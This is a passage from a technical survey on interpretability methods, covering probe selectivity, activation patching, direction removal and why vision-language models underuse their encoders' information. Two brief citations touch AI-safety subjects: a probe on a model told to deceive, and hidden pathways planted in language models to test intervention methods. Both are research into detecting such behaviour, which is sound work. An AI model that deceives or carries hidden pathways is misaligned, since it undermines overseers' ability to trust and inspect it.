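A probe can also succeed by recognising what is in the input and memorising the answer that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that read a word's part of speech from a language model. For comparison, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They define

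selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes do about equally well on the real task, but the network is much better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced control accuracy to 80.6% but real accuracy only to 97.2%. Dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

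For images, the equivalent of a word is a category that recurs across photographs. Suppose we train a probe to predict whether the animal in a photograph is a predator, using many photographs of each of 200 species. For the control, we toss a coin once for each species and give all its photographs the resulting label.

| Species | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | Predator | No |
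| Otter | Predator | Yes |
| Zebra | Not a predator | No |
| Rabbit | Not a predator | Yes |

If the probe scores 95% with the real labels and 91% with the control labels, its selectivity is 4 points. It could have reached 91% just by identifying each species and memorising its label, so the 95% is little evidence that the encoder represents predators as such. If a more restricted probe scores 93% and 62%, its selectivity is 31 points, and memorisation is a much weaker explanation for its accuracy on the real labels.

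Even a linear probe can memorize labels if the encoder gives all photographs of a species nearly identical features. Each species then behaves like a single point, so Cover's result applies to the number of species instead of the number of photographs. A probe on 768 features could fit any labels for 769 species, and more photographs of the same species wouldn't prevent it. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* studies this capacity by giving random binary labels to whole object classes. With such labels, a linear boundary can separate at most about twice as many classes as there are features, a limit it reaches when each class shrinks to a point.

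Testing on species absent from training is a stronger safeguard. Control accuracy then falls to 50%, because a new species' coin toss can't be predicted from the training data. If the probe still classifies predators correctly, it can't be using a memorised list, although it may be relying on a new species' resemblance to a familiar one.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the answers, not that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* also objects that fixed random labels create an unnatural task, for which the best possible model only memorises.

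Some image studies shuffle the labels of individual images instead. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) calls this a control task, and *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that ImageNet probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.02% to 0.20%, where chance is 0.1%. This check can reveal leaks between training and test data. But labels shuffled image by image follow no rule that carries over to new images, so even a probe that could memorise a great deal would score near chance on them. Shuffling therefore can't replace a control in which each category keeps the same label.

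### Correlated cues

If most photographs of workers in danger come from one muddy building site, a probe for danger can succeed by detecting mud. Matched pairs of images remove such cues. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, made 355 pairs of construction scenes by pasting the same worker near an excavator in one copy and far from it in the other. Every background appears once with each label, so the background alone can't predict the label.

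Zhou divided the pairs into five groups, called folds, and tested on each fold after training on the other four. Both images of a pair stayed in the same fold, so no test scene appeared in training. If a pair were split, a probe that had learned to identify the scene would tend to give the test image its twin's label, which would be wrong and would lower the score. In datasets where several photographs of a scene share a label, splitting them inflates the score instead.

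A probe inside the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL distinguished near from far on the edited pairs with an AUC of 0.82. On 140 unedited photographs, half showing a worker inside the excavator's operating radius, its AUC was 0.521, barely better than guessing. Zhou points out that the real photographs had several workers, varied viewpoints and labels based on human judgement, whereas the labels of the edited pairs were set by distance within the picture. The probe had therefore found something that tracks the position of a single pasted worker, which is a much narrower property than being "close enough to be in danger".

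The direction a probe finds can also depend on the dataset used to train it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes for 32 concepts on one frozen scene classifier, once with the ADE20K dataset and once with Pascal, without editing either. The probes worked reasonably well, with an average AUC above 0.85. But on average, the two directions for the same concept were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only 0.078. For "rock", the AUCs were 0.926 and 0.828, and the cosine similarity was −0.024.

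They suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. Noise could also make the directions differ, since many different weightings can give similar predictions. Training two probes on separate halves of one dataset would show how much noise contributes. In either case, the direction a probe learns for "rock" from one dataset isn't necessarily the model's own direction for rocks.

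When researchers can't build matched pairs, they can shuffle labels within groups that share a suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, where a state's position partly predicts its label. Shuffling labels among states at the same position preserves the link between position and label but breaks any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other. With photographs, researchers could shuffle labels among pictures from the same camera.

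### Mirage Probes

Several of these problems appear together in *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026). Vision-language models often answer questions about a picture confidently when no picture is present, which earlier researchers called a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues asked whether models also answer without using the picture when there is one, and whether a probe can detect this. Their main results come from two models, Ovis2.5-2B and a much larger Qwen3-VL, and three question sets, including VQA-RAD, which covers medical scans.

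You can't tell from an answer alone whether the model used the picture, so the researchers ran every question with and without it. They labelled the response with the picture "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts). They labelled it "non-mirage" if the response without the picture was uncertain or described the question as impossible to answer. They discarded ambiguous cases.

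A mirage-like label doesn't establish that the model ignored the picture. A model asked whether a scan shows pneumonia might answer "no" based on the healthy lungs in the scan, but also guess "no" when it is given no scan.

To reduce differences in wording, the researchers had another language model paraphrase each question four times. If the five versions produced both kinds of response, they kept one of each as a pair, so the two responses in a pair came from the same picture and nearly the same question. For Ovis on VQA-RAD, this left only 49 pairs. They trained some probes on pairs and others on a larger set of unpaired responses, and tested all of them on unpaired responses.

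They also trained a text-only baseline, a Naive Bayes classifier that predicts the label from the words and two-word phrases in the response. The table shows accuracy for Ovis on VQA-RAD, using the outputs of the language model's layers.

| Method | Trained on pairs | Trained on all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | 61.9% | 75.4% |
| Logistic regression | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| Small neural network | 72.2% | 67.2% |
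| Difference probe | 97.4% | 98.3% |

Without pairing, the words alone predict the label better than the activations do. Phrases of uncertainty were 22.6 percentage points more common in non-mirage responses before pairing and 8.2 points more common after. With pairing, logistic regression beats the baseline by 13 points, which is the study's best evidence that the activations contain something beyond word choice.

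Ben-Levi and colleagues say in their abstract that the baseline rules out surface differences in wording, but that claim is too strong. A word-counting classifier trained on 98 responses is a weak baseline, especially since most of the probes use activations averaged over the text of the response. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on probing language models, recommends comparing a probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. Here, that might be a probe trained on the activations of a separate language model that is given the same responses without the image.

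The difference probe has a much easier task than the others. Its input is the activations with the picture minus those without it, and the labels come from comparing the responses from those same two runs. The two responses use nearly the same words when the label is "mirage-like", whereas one of them says that the model can't answer when the label is "non-mirage". A probe could detect this difference in wording without finding any internal sign that the model ignored the picture. The text-only baseline isn't a fair comparison because it was given only the response with the picture. Anyone with both responses could score 100% by applying the labelling rule.

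The researchers also used test accuracy to choose among three ways of averaging the activations. For attention heads, they reported the best test result across all heads and layers, so luck inflates those scores by an unknown amount.

They propose that mirages occur either because the model relies on the wording of the question or because it constructs a false image internally and answers as if that image were real. Their evidence is that probes work best on VQA-RAD, where another language model judged that 98% of the questions with mirage-like responses required the picture, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. But the three benchmarks also differ in subject and format, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. If the two mechanisms were interfering with each other, we might expect training only on questions that require the picture to improve accuracy, but it remained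 near 60%.

Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and their central finding as correlational. Their claim that cleaning up question wording can't fix the second kind of mirage depends on the same hypothesis. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that they never tested the models with a wrong image. If a model gave the same answer when the scan was swapped for one with a different correct answer, that would be more direct evidence that it had ignored the picture.

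## Does the model use what a probe can read?

We often can't tell from a probe whether a model uses a property, because a property can be decodable from the features without affecting the output. Suppose one feature marks pictures taken outdoors, but every later layer gives it a weight of zero. A probe could read "outdoors" perfectly, yet changing the feature would never change the model's answer. To find out what a model uses, researchers change its activations and see whether the output changes.

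### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of the activations a model computes for one image with those from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for language models, and it works the same way for images:

1. Choose two images that differ in one respect and get different answers, such as a "clean" picture of two blocks and a "corrupted" copy with one block missing.
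2. Run the model on the clean image and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the corrupted image, but overwrite the activations of a chosen token at a chosen layer with the stored ones. Let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Compare the output with that of the unpatched runs, then repeat for other tokens and layers.

A common measure is the logit difference, LD, which is the model's score for the clean answer minus its score for the corrupted answer, before the softmax. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) converts it into a recovery score:

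recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean image, −2 on the corrupted image and 1 after patching, the patch has recovered half of the drop.

Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Copying from clean to corrupted tests whether the activations are enough to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether the model needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results can differ. If the answer requires two components, A and B, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't change it.

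A successful patch shows that the chosen activations carry some difference between the two images that affects the answer, but it doesn't identify that difference. If removing a block also makes the picture brighter, the patch alone can't separate the effect of the count from that of brightness.

### Removing what a probe reads

The other common intervention starts from the probe. Let ŵ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Removing the direction it reads turns the features h into

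h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

The dog probe in the first worked example had weights (1, −1). Image 1 had features (3, 1), which become (2, 2), so the probe's score falls from 2 to 0 and no longer indicates whether the image shows a dog.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) used removal to test whether language models use a property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the steps. Researchers first check that the property is decodable, then remove it and measure how much worse the model does its own task. If the model uses the property, performance should drop more than when they remove the same amount of random information, and adding the property back should restore most of it.

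Removing a direction tests whether the model uses it only if researchers measure the model's output. *From Edges to Depth* removed the depth direction but measured the effect on the depth probe. The probe's error rose by 49% to 165%, whereas removing random directions made little difference at most layers. Both results follow from the algebra. Removing the depth direction makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every patch, so the probe predicts the same constant everywhere. A random direction among 768 dimensions is almost at right angles to the depth direction, so removing it barely affects the prediction. The experiment therefore can't show that the image classifier uses depth.

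The same paper swapped only the depth component between 20 pairs of images and used probes in later layers to measure the effect. Swaps in the middle layers kept 76% of their effect one layer later, while swaps in early layers kept under 5% after two layers. So later layers respond to this component, but the paper doesn't report whether the model's classification changed.

Removal can also be incomplete. Suppose a property z is either −1 or +1 and the model stores it twice, as features (z, z). A probe that reads only the first feature predicts z perfectly. Removing that probe's direction leaves (0, z), from which a new probe can recover z. Even if the model's output doesn't change after the removal, the model may still be using z.

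*Refit the Probe* (2026) found something similar in sequence models performing formal tasks such as matching brackets. Removing the probe's direction reduced performance far more than any of 200 control removals did, but it did not erase the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to fit a new probe after each removal and project out its direction too, but each round risks deleting something else the model needs. Mean projection instead removes the direction between the two classes' average features. In the example, that direction is the diagonal, so removing it once erases both copies.

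### Which parts of a probe's direction matter?

A probe's direction can mix components that the model uses with others that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model judged factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive, and a linear probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

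Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 16,384 of these directions, usually called sparse features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly a small change in each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The tops of the two lists shared only 11% to 14% of their entries, though that is far more than expected by chance.

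They then removed sets of 16 sparse features and counted how often the answer flipped. The last column shows how far the probe's reading moved, relative to its usual size.

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Shift in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| 16 chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 high on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
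| 16 most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 with the largest estimated effect on the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 at random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The set of sparse features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as the set that was high on both rankings, but flipped half as many of the model's answers. A set's effect on the probe is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model.

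The paper's title overstates its results, because removing the whole probe direction did change the model's answers. More specifically, the study found that the probe's weights alone don't show which parts of that direction matter. One reason is that a sparse feature can align with the probe but never be active, in which case removing it does nothing. Once the researchers took activity into account, they found an effective set of features without using any information about the model's output. The study covers one layer of one language model, so we don't know whether probes on image encoders behave the same way.

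### A transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching and probes on the same image model. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32, a 12-layer vision transformer, to count from one to ten. The pictures contained black squares that each filled one patch and black rectangles that each filled three. They made 100 pictures for each count and kept a quarter for testing. The model reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test pictures.

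In their main example, the clean picture contains square A and rectangle B, and the corrupted picture contains only A. They ran six patching experiments at every layer.

| Activations moved | From | Into | Answer changes | Layers where this works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle B | Two-object run | One-object run | From 1 to 2 | Early |
| Empty patches in B's place | One-object run | Two-object run | From 2 to 1 | Early |
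| Square A | Two-object run | One-object run | From 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Square A | One-object run | Two-object run | From 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS token | Two-object run | One-object run | From 1 to 2 | Final |
| CLS token | One-object run | Two-object run | From 2 to 1 | Final |

The results for square A are surprising because A is in both pictures, so moving its token neither adds nor removes an object. By the middle layers, attention must have put something into A's token that depends on the rest of the picture.

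Huang and Chang also trained linear probes at each layer to predict the count from one object token, one background token or the CLS token. In the middle layers, probes on object tokens were still inaccurate, even though patching those tokens changed the answer. In the final layers, probes on object tokens exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% in the middle layers, well before the layers where patching that token could change the answer.

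Huang and Chang propose that the early layers process each patch locally. In the middle layers, attention reads partial information about the count from object tokens and writes it into the CLS token. The CLS token already contains a fairly accurate count by then, but later layers can still overwrite a patched value. By the final layers, the CLS token has settled, so the count in the other tokens no longer matters. They call this account preliminary.

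The architecture guarantees part of the pattern. A standard vision transformer classifies from the CLS token alone, so after the last attention step the answer depends only on that token, and changing an object token can't affect it. Results from earlier layers, where attention could still move information between tokens, are more informative.

Tests on pictures with more objects suggest that the middle-layer tokens don't hold an exact count. For one picture with a rectangle and three squares, the corrupted copy kept only the rectangle. Moving the rectangle's token from the clean run into the corrupted run raised the answer from one to two at layers 6 to 8 (numbered from zero). Moving one square's token as well raised it to three at layers 6 and 7, but moving two squares' tokens never produced the correct answer of four. The tokens seem to push the answer towards the clean picture's count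 without specifying it, which fits their low probe accuracy.

However, the probes were given a harder task. Each probe had to distinguish ten counts across random layouts, while a patch only had to carry the difference between one object and two in a fixed layout. A probe trained on matched pairs of one- and two-object pictures might do much better on the middle-layer object tokens, so that comparison is needed to support the claim that these tokens are influential but barely decodable.

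Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of pictures and found the same general pattern, but all their results come from one trained copy of one model. They show that what a probe decodes can differ from what the model uses, but not how often this happens in models of natural images. Later sections cover interventions on models that read diagrams and on transformers that judge whether two objects match.

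### The same inference in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they decode what a person is looking at from brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise the "decoder's dictum", the claim that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. By representation they mean a state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

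Ritchie and colleagues' best example concerns motion. Most cells in the visual area V5/MT respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet in one brain-scanning study, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT. They cite later work that attributes this gap to a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which V5/MT lacks.

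A probe can also miss information that is present. Single-cell recordings show that certain areas of the macaque brain strongly represent face identity, but a classifier could not decode identity from scans of those areas.

Defenders of the dictum argue that a linear classifier is a reasonable stand-in for a neuron, which also combines many inputs. Ritchie and colleagues reply that the classifier will use any combination that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* illustrates this with a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal digits, although the two forms represent a number differently.

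Checking the decoder against behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is enough, because a brain area can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. They recommend using the structure of brain activity to predict behaviour through a psychological model. In some studies, for example, people categorised objects faster when that activity was further from the classifier's decision boundary.

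Some of these problems arise because brain scanners average over many cells. Researchers avoid them in artificial networks by recording every activation exactly. They can also change any activation, which is a more direct test of use than predicting behaviour. But a linear probe on an image model, like a classifier on brain scans, can still find combinations that the rest of the system doesn't use.

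### Shape in networks that classify by texture

Before patching was common in image models, researchers compared what they could decode from a network with what it answered. One such test uses pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) recounts that people usually answer "cat", while convolutional networks more often answer "elephant".

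Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether convolutional networks had lost information about shape. They trained linear probes on the last convolutional layer of two frozen ImageNet classifiers. The probes chose among 16 classes, so chance accuracy was 6.25%.

| Network | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape probe | Texture probe |
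|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 32.1% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 41.1% | 66.2% | 80.9% |

In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture, even though texture influenced the network's answers more. Some of the gap between the probes and the answers arises because the probes were trained on these unusual pictures, while the networks' own classifiers were trained only on ordinary photographs.

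Shape accuracy fell in the layers after the last convolution, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that these layers remove shape information. In ResNet-50, accuracy fell when the network averaged its features over the image, possibly because averaging discards their layout.

How much a network relies on shape also depends on its training data. Of a standard ResNet-50's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 19.5% matched the shape. Hermann and colleagues raised this to 62.2% with colour distortion, blur, noise, less severe cropping and longer training, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. *Err on the Side of Texture* later examined which textures networks associate with which objects. It found some expected associations, such as a waffle pattern with a waffle iron, and some unexpected ones, such as polka dots with a shower curtain.

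More recent encoders can also contain class information that they don't seem to need. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studies register tokens, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the picture. The object's class can be decoded from individual registers. Setting all four registers in a small DINOv3 to zero after every layer lowered ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, but the paper argues that this kind of test overstates how much the model depends on the registers' content.

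But accuracy was 62.1% when the researchers replaced the registers with their average over many images, and 62.0% when they used registers from other images. For these tasks, the model needs plausible values in the registers, but not their information about the particular image. Testing only with zeros would have wrongly suggested that the model relies on that information.

### When interventions mislead

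Zeros are an extreme case, but many interventions put a model into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. In their example, a small network has four inputs and three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5),
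u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5),
u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄).

The network adds the three units and outputs "class A" if the total is above zero. To turn class B inputs into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | x₁ to x₄ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
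| Class B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both shifted inputs as class A. For the first input, however, this answer comes entirely from u₃, which is never active for a natural input. The intervention appears to succeed, but we learn nothing from it about how the network normally recognises class A.

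*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how serious this problem is by planting hidden pathways, silent on every test prompt, in four language models. The riskiest method trains a direction to produce the desired change in the answer. On a task about pronouns, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range.

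In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but checking each unit's range can miss interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. The check caught 80% to 94% of these when the planted pathways pushed units out of range, but at most 2.6% when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

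Huang and Chang's patches create unnatural combinations of this kind. When Huang and Chang move square A's token from a two-object picture into a one-object picture, that token reflects two objects while the others reflect one. The changed answer shows that later layers can respond to the token, but the token could have a smaller effect in a natural picture.

An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in language models, which become active when researchers disable the usual ones. In one study, these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A patch can also be too small to have an effect. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that patching only the last token, a common practice with language models, doesn't work in vision-language models because the visual information is spread over many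 image tokens.

The same explanation could apply to the counting model. In its final layers, a probe can decode the count from background tokens as well as object tokens, so replacing one object's token leaves many other copies of the count in place. None of the six experiments replaced every patch token at once. Doing so in the last few layers would show whether the CLS token has stopped reading from them.

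Because single interventions can fail in these ways, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several tests. Patching should restore the behaviour, removal should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the proposed mechanism should preserve it, and the results should hold on new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control. Huang and Chang patched in both directions and tested more pairs of pictures, but they report no control with unrelated states, such as moving a token from a different picture with the same number of objects.

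## Why do vision-language models fail questions that their image encoders seem to answer?

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. They often answer visual questions much less accurately than a readout of their own image encoder does. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) matched points between pairs of pictures with 82% accuracy by comparing one encoder's features directly. When they connected the same encoder to a language model and asked the combined model to match the points, its accuracy was 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

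The language model may fail to use the features it receives, the information may be lost on its way through the model, or the direct readout may have had an easier task. Some evidence supports each explanation, and how much each contributes varies by task.

### How the models are built

Most vision-language models have three parts. The image encoder turns the picture into patch tokens. The projector, a small network, converts each patch token into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model receives these vectors followed by the question, and generates its answer one token at a time. The language model is usually the largest part. In Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the models that Theodoridis and colleagues probed, the encoder has about 300 million parameters, the projector 100 million and the language model 1.7 billion.

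In these language models, a token can attend only to tokens that come before it. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* that when the image comes first, as it usually does, the image tokens can't change in response to the question, though the question's tokens can draw on them. Rahmanzadehgervi (2024) suggested in *Vision language models are blind* that this order of processing is one reason models struggle with shapes that touch or overlap.

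### Six tasks with identical encoders

Fu and colleagues used existing models that each connect the language model Vicuna to one of four frozen image encoders: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. The developers of these models had trained only the projector, so each encoder had the same weights inside the model as when Fu and colleagues read it directly.

| Task | Question | Direct readout |
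|---|---|---|
| Semantic matching | Which of four marked points is the same part as a reference point on a similar object? | Choose the patch features most similar to the reference |
| Functional matching | Which point serves the same purpose, such as a handle? | Same |
| Low-level matching | Which point is the same place in the scene, after a change of light or viewpoint? | Same |
| Depth order | Which of two boxed objects is closer? | Predict depth, then compare the averages in the two boxes |
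| Art style | Which of two paintings matches the style of a third? | Compare how features occur together |
| Odd one out | Which of three or four pictures shows a different object? | Choose the CLS token least similar to the others |

Only the depth readout needed training. It was a decoder like El Banani and colleagues' and was trained on indoor scenes. The art-style readout chooses the painting whose matrix G = FFᵀ is closer to the reference's, where F has one column of features per patch. G records how strongly each pair of features occurs together across the picture, regardless of where.

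Fu and colleagues also measured a blind baseline, a vision-language model's score when the image is removed or blank. The table gives the results for DINOv2.

| Task | Chance | Direct readout | Vision-language model | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic matching | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Functional matching | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Low-level matching | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
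| Depth order | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Odd one out | 32.5% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The model scored well above chance on the depth task, at 65.3%, but it scored 59.7% in the blind baseline, so seeing the image added less than six points. The question names the two objects, such as a table and a bookcase, so a model can guess from how rooms are usually arranged.

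Averaged over the four encoders, the vision-language model was less accurate than the direct readout by margins ranging from 15 points (semantic matching) to 45 points (low-level matching). The direct readout also failed on functional matching with SigLIP, where it scored 24.8%, no better than guessing.

Fu and colleagues found that the models chose each answer letter about as often with a picture as without one. They concluded that the models don't use the image and that their answers reflect the language model's bias toward certain letters. But similar totals are weak evidence for this. If a model answers A, B, A, B with the pictures and B, A, B, A without them, the totals are identical even though the pictures changed every answer. A model could also use the picture, fail to work out the answer and default to the letter it is biased toward. Comparing the answers question by question would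 be a better test.

The encoders' ranking changed too. DINOv2 came first on five of the six tasks with the direct readout but on none of them inside a vision-language model, and it fell from first to last on low-level matching. Fu and colleagues therefore warn against judging encoders by the vision-language models built on them, a practice that had favoured encoders trained on images and text.

However, the new ranking isn't very informative, because most of the scores are near or below chance. All four vision-language models clearly beat chance only on depth order, where they scored between 62.3% and 66.3%. Yang and colleagues compared 70 encoders and found that the two kinds of ranking are moderately related.

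The gap also appears when developers train the encoder together with the rest of the model instead of freezing it. Fu and colleagues found similar drops in three such models, InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL.

### Did the direct readout have an easier task?

For the three matching tasks, Fu and colleagues located the marked points and gave the readout the positions to compare, so it had to do only the comparison. The vision-language model had to find the small circles in the pictures, read the letters beside them, work out which one was the reference, compare the points and then name a letter. A failure at any of these steps gives a wrong answer.

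The vision-language model also received the pictures stitched together at low resolution. If two square pictures share one 224-pixel input, each covers only 64 of DINOv2's 256 patches. But stitching doesn't fully explain the failure. Fu and colleagues repeated the odd-one-out task with three models that accept separate images. Qwen-VL reached 43.0%, or 45.2% with a solved example in the prompt, but the other two stayed close to chance.

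A readout can also have an advantage without any training. The researchers chose cosine similarity knowing that it suits point matching, while the language model had to infer what kind of comparison to make from the wording of the question alone.

Training a readout at the output as well as at the encoder makes the comparison fairer. *Response Wide Shut?* did this for several vision-language models, using linear probes on averaged features. The table shows its results for LLaVA-1.5, which joins a CLIP encoder to Vicuna.

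| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Output probe | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting from one to four | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

On breeds and species, the text answers are 65 points less accurate than the encoder probe. The probe's training can't fully explain this gap, because a probe with the same kind of training at the output is almost as inaccurate as the text answers. But the output only has to carry the model's answer, right or wrong, so the output probe may mostly be detecting that answer. Its low score therefore doesn't show where the species information went.

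The output probe is more informative when its results differ from the text answers. On one set of everyday photographs, the output probe for InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, was 95.0% accurate, while the model's text answers were 70.0% accurate. The probe could often recover the right category from the model's output when the text answer was wrong.

*Response Wide Shut?* suggests that LLaVA-1.5 does badly on dog breeds partly because dog breeds appear in only 0.17% of the examples used to train the projector and language model together. In LLaVA-NeXT, a later version, increasing the language model from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy on dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the encoder probe's accuracy stayed near 91%.

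The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. Text answers about spatial relations are 13 points more accurate than the encoder probe, probably because the probe reads averaged patches and so misses most of their layout. *Response Wide Shut?* instead attributes the gap to the encoder failing to capture how objects are arranged. That can't be right, because everything the language model learns about the picture comes from the encoder. Wording and guesswork can't account for the text answers' 63.0% accuracy either, since a blind baseline using Vicuna alone scored only 25.6%.

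### What happens when the text answer gets training too?

Shkolnikov (2026) tested this on the finger-angle task described earlier. The paper's headline comparison is an error of 6.1 degrees for a linear probe, 20.0 degrees for text, and 6.5 degrees for text after light fine-tuning. These numbers come from three different models (SigLIP 2, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma 3 4B), so the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone make a better comparison.

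| Readout of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average error |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 7.28° |
| Text, direct question | 39.3° |
| Text, step-by-step reasoning | 139.3° |
| Text, three solved examples | 20.0° |
| Text, after fine-tuning | 7.45° |

The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a learned correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. The correction therefore has few parameters. Fine-tuning on 2,000 images, fewer than the 6,400 used for the probe, brought the text answers almost to the probe's level.

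Much of this improvement may come from learning which angles are typical rather than from seeing the hand better. The angles of the thumb have a standard deviation of 4.9 degrees, and those of the other fingers 13.0 to 16.2 degrees. If the angles are roughly normally distributed, always giving each finger's average angle would produce an error of about 10 degrees. The untuned text answers were therefore worse than a constant guess, and fine-tuning could have reduced the error from 20 to 10 degrees just by teaching the model these averages.

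The remaining improvement must come from the picture. R², which is 0 for a constant guess, was 0.299 for the fine-tuned text answers and 0.435 for the probe. The gap when both are trained is much smaller than the threefold difference in the headline. For tasks like this one, a probe's score should at least be compared with a constant guess and with text answers from a model that has seen examples of the task.

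### Does the information disappear on the way?

If the projector or the language model destroyed the information, a readout should work at the encoder and fail at a later stage. Fu and colleagues applied their direct readouts to the image tokens after the projector and after each layer of the language model, for the three matching tasks and art style. Accuracy generally held up until the last layer, where it fell sharply for DINOv2 on functional matching and art style.

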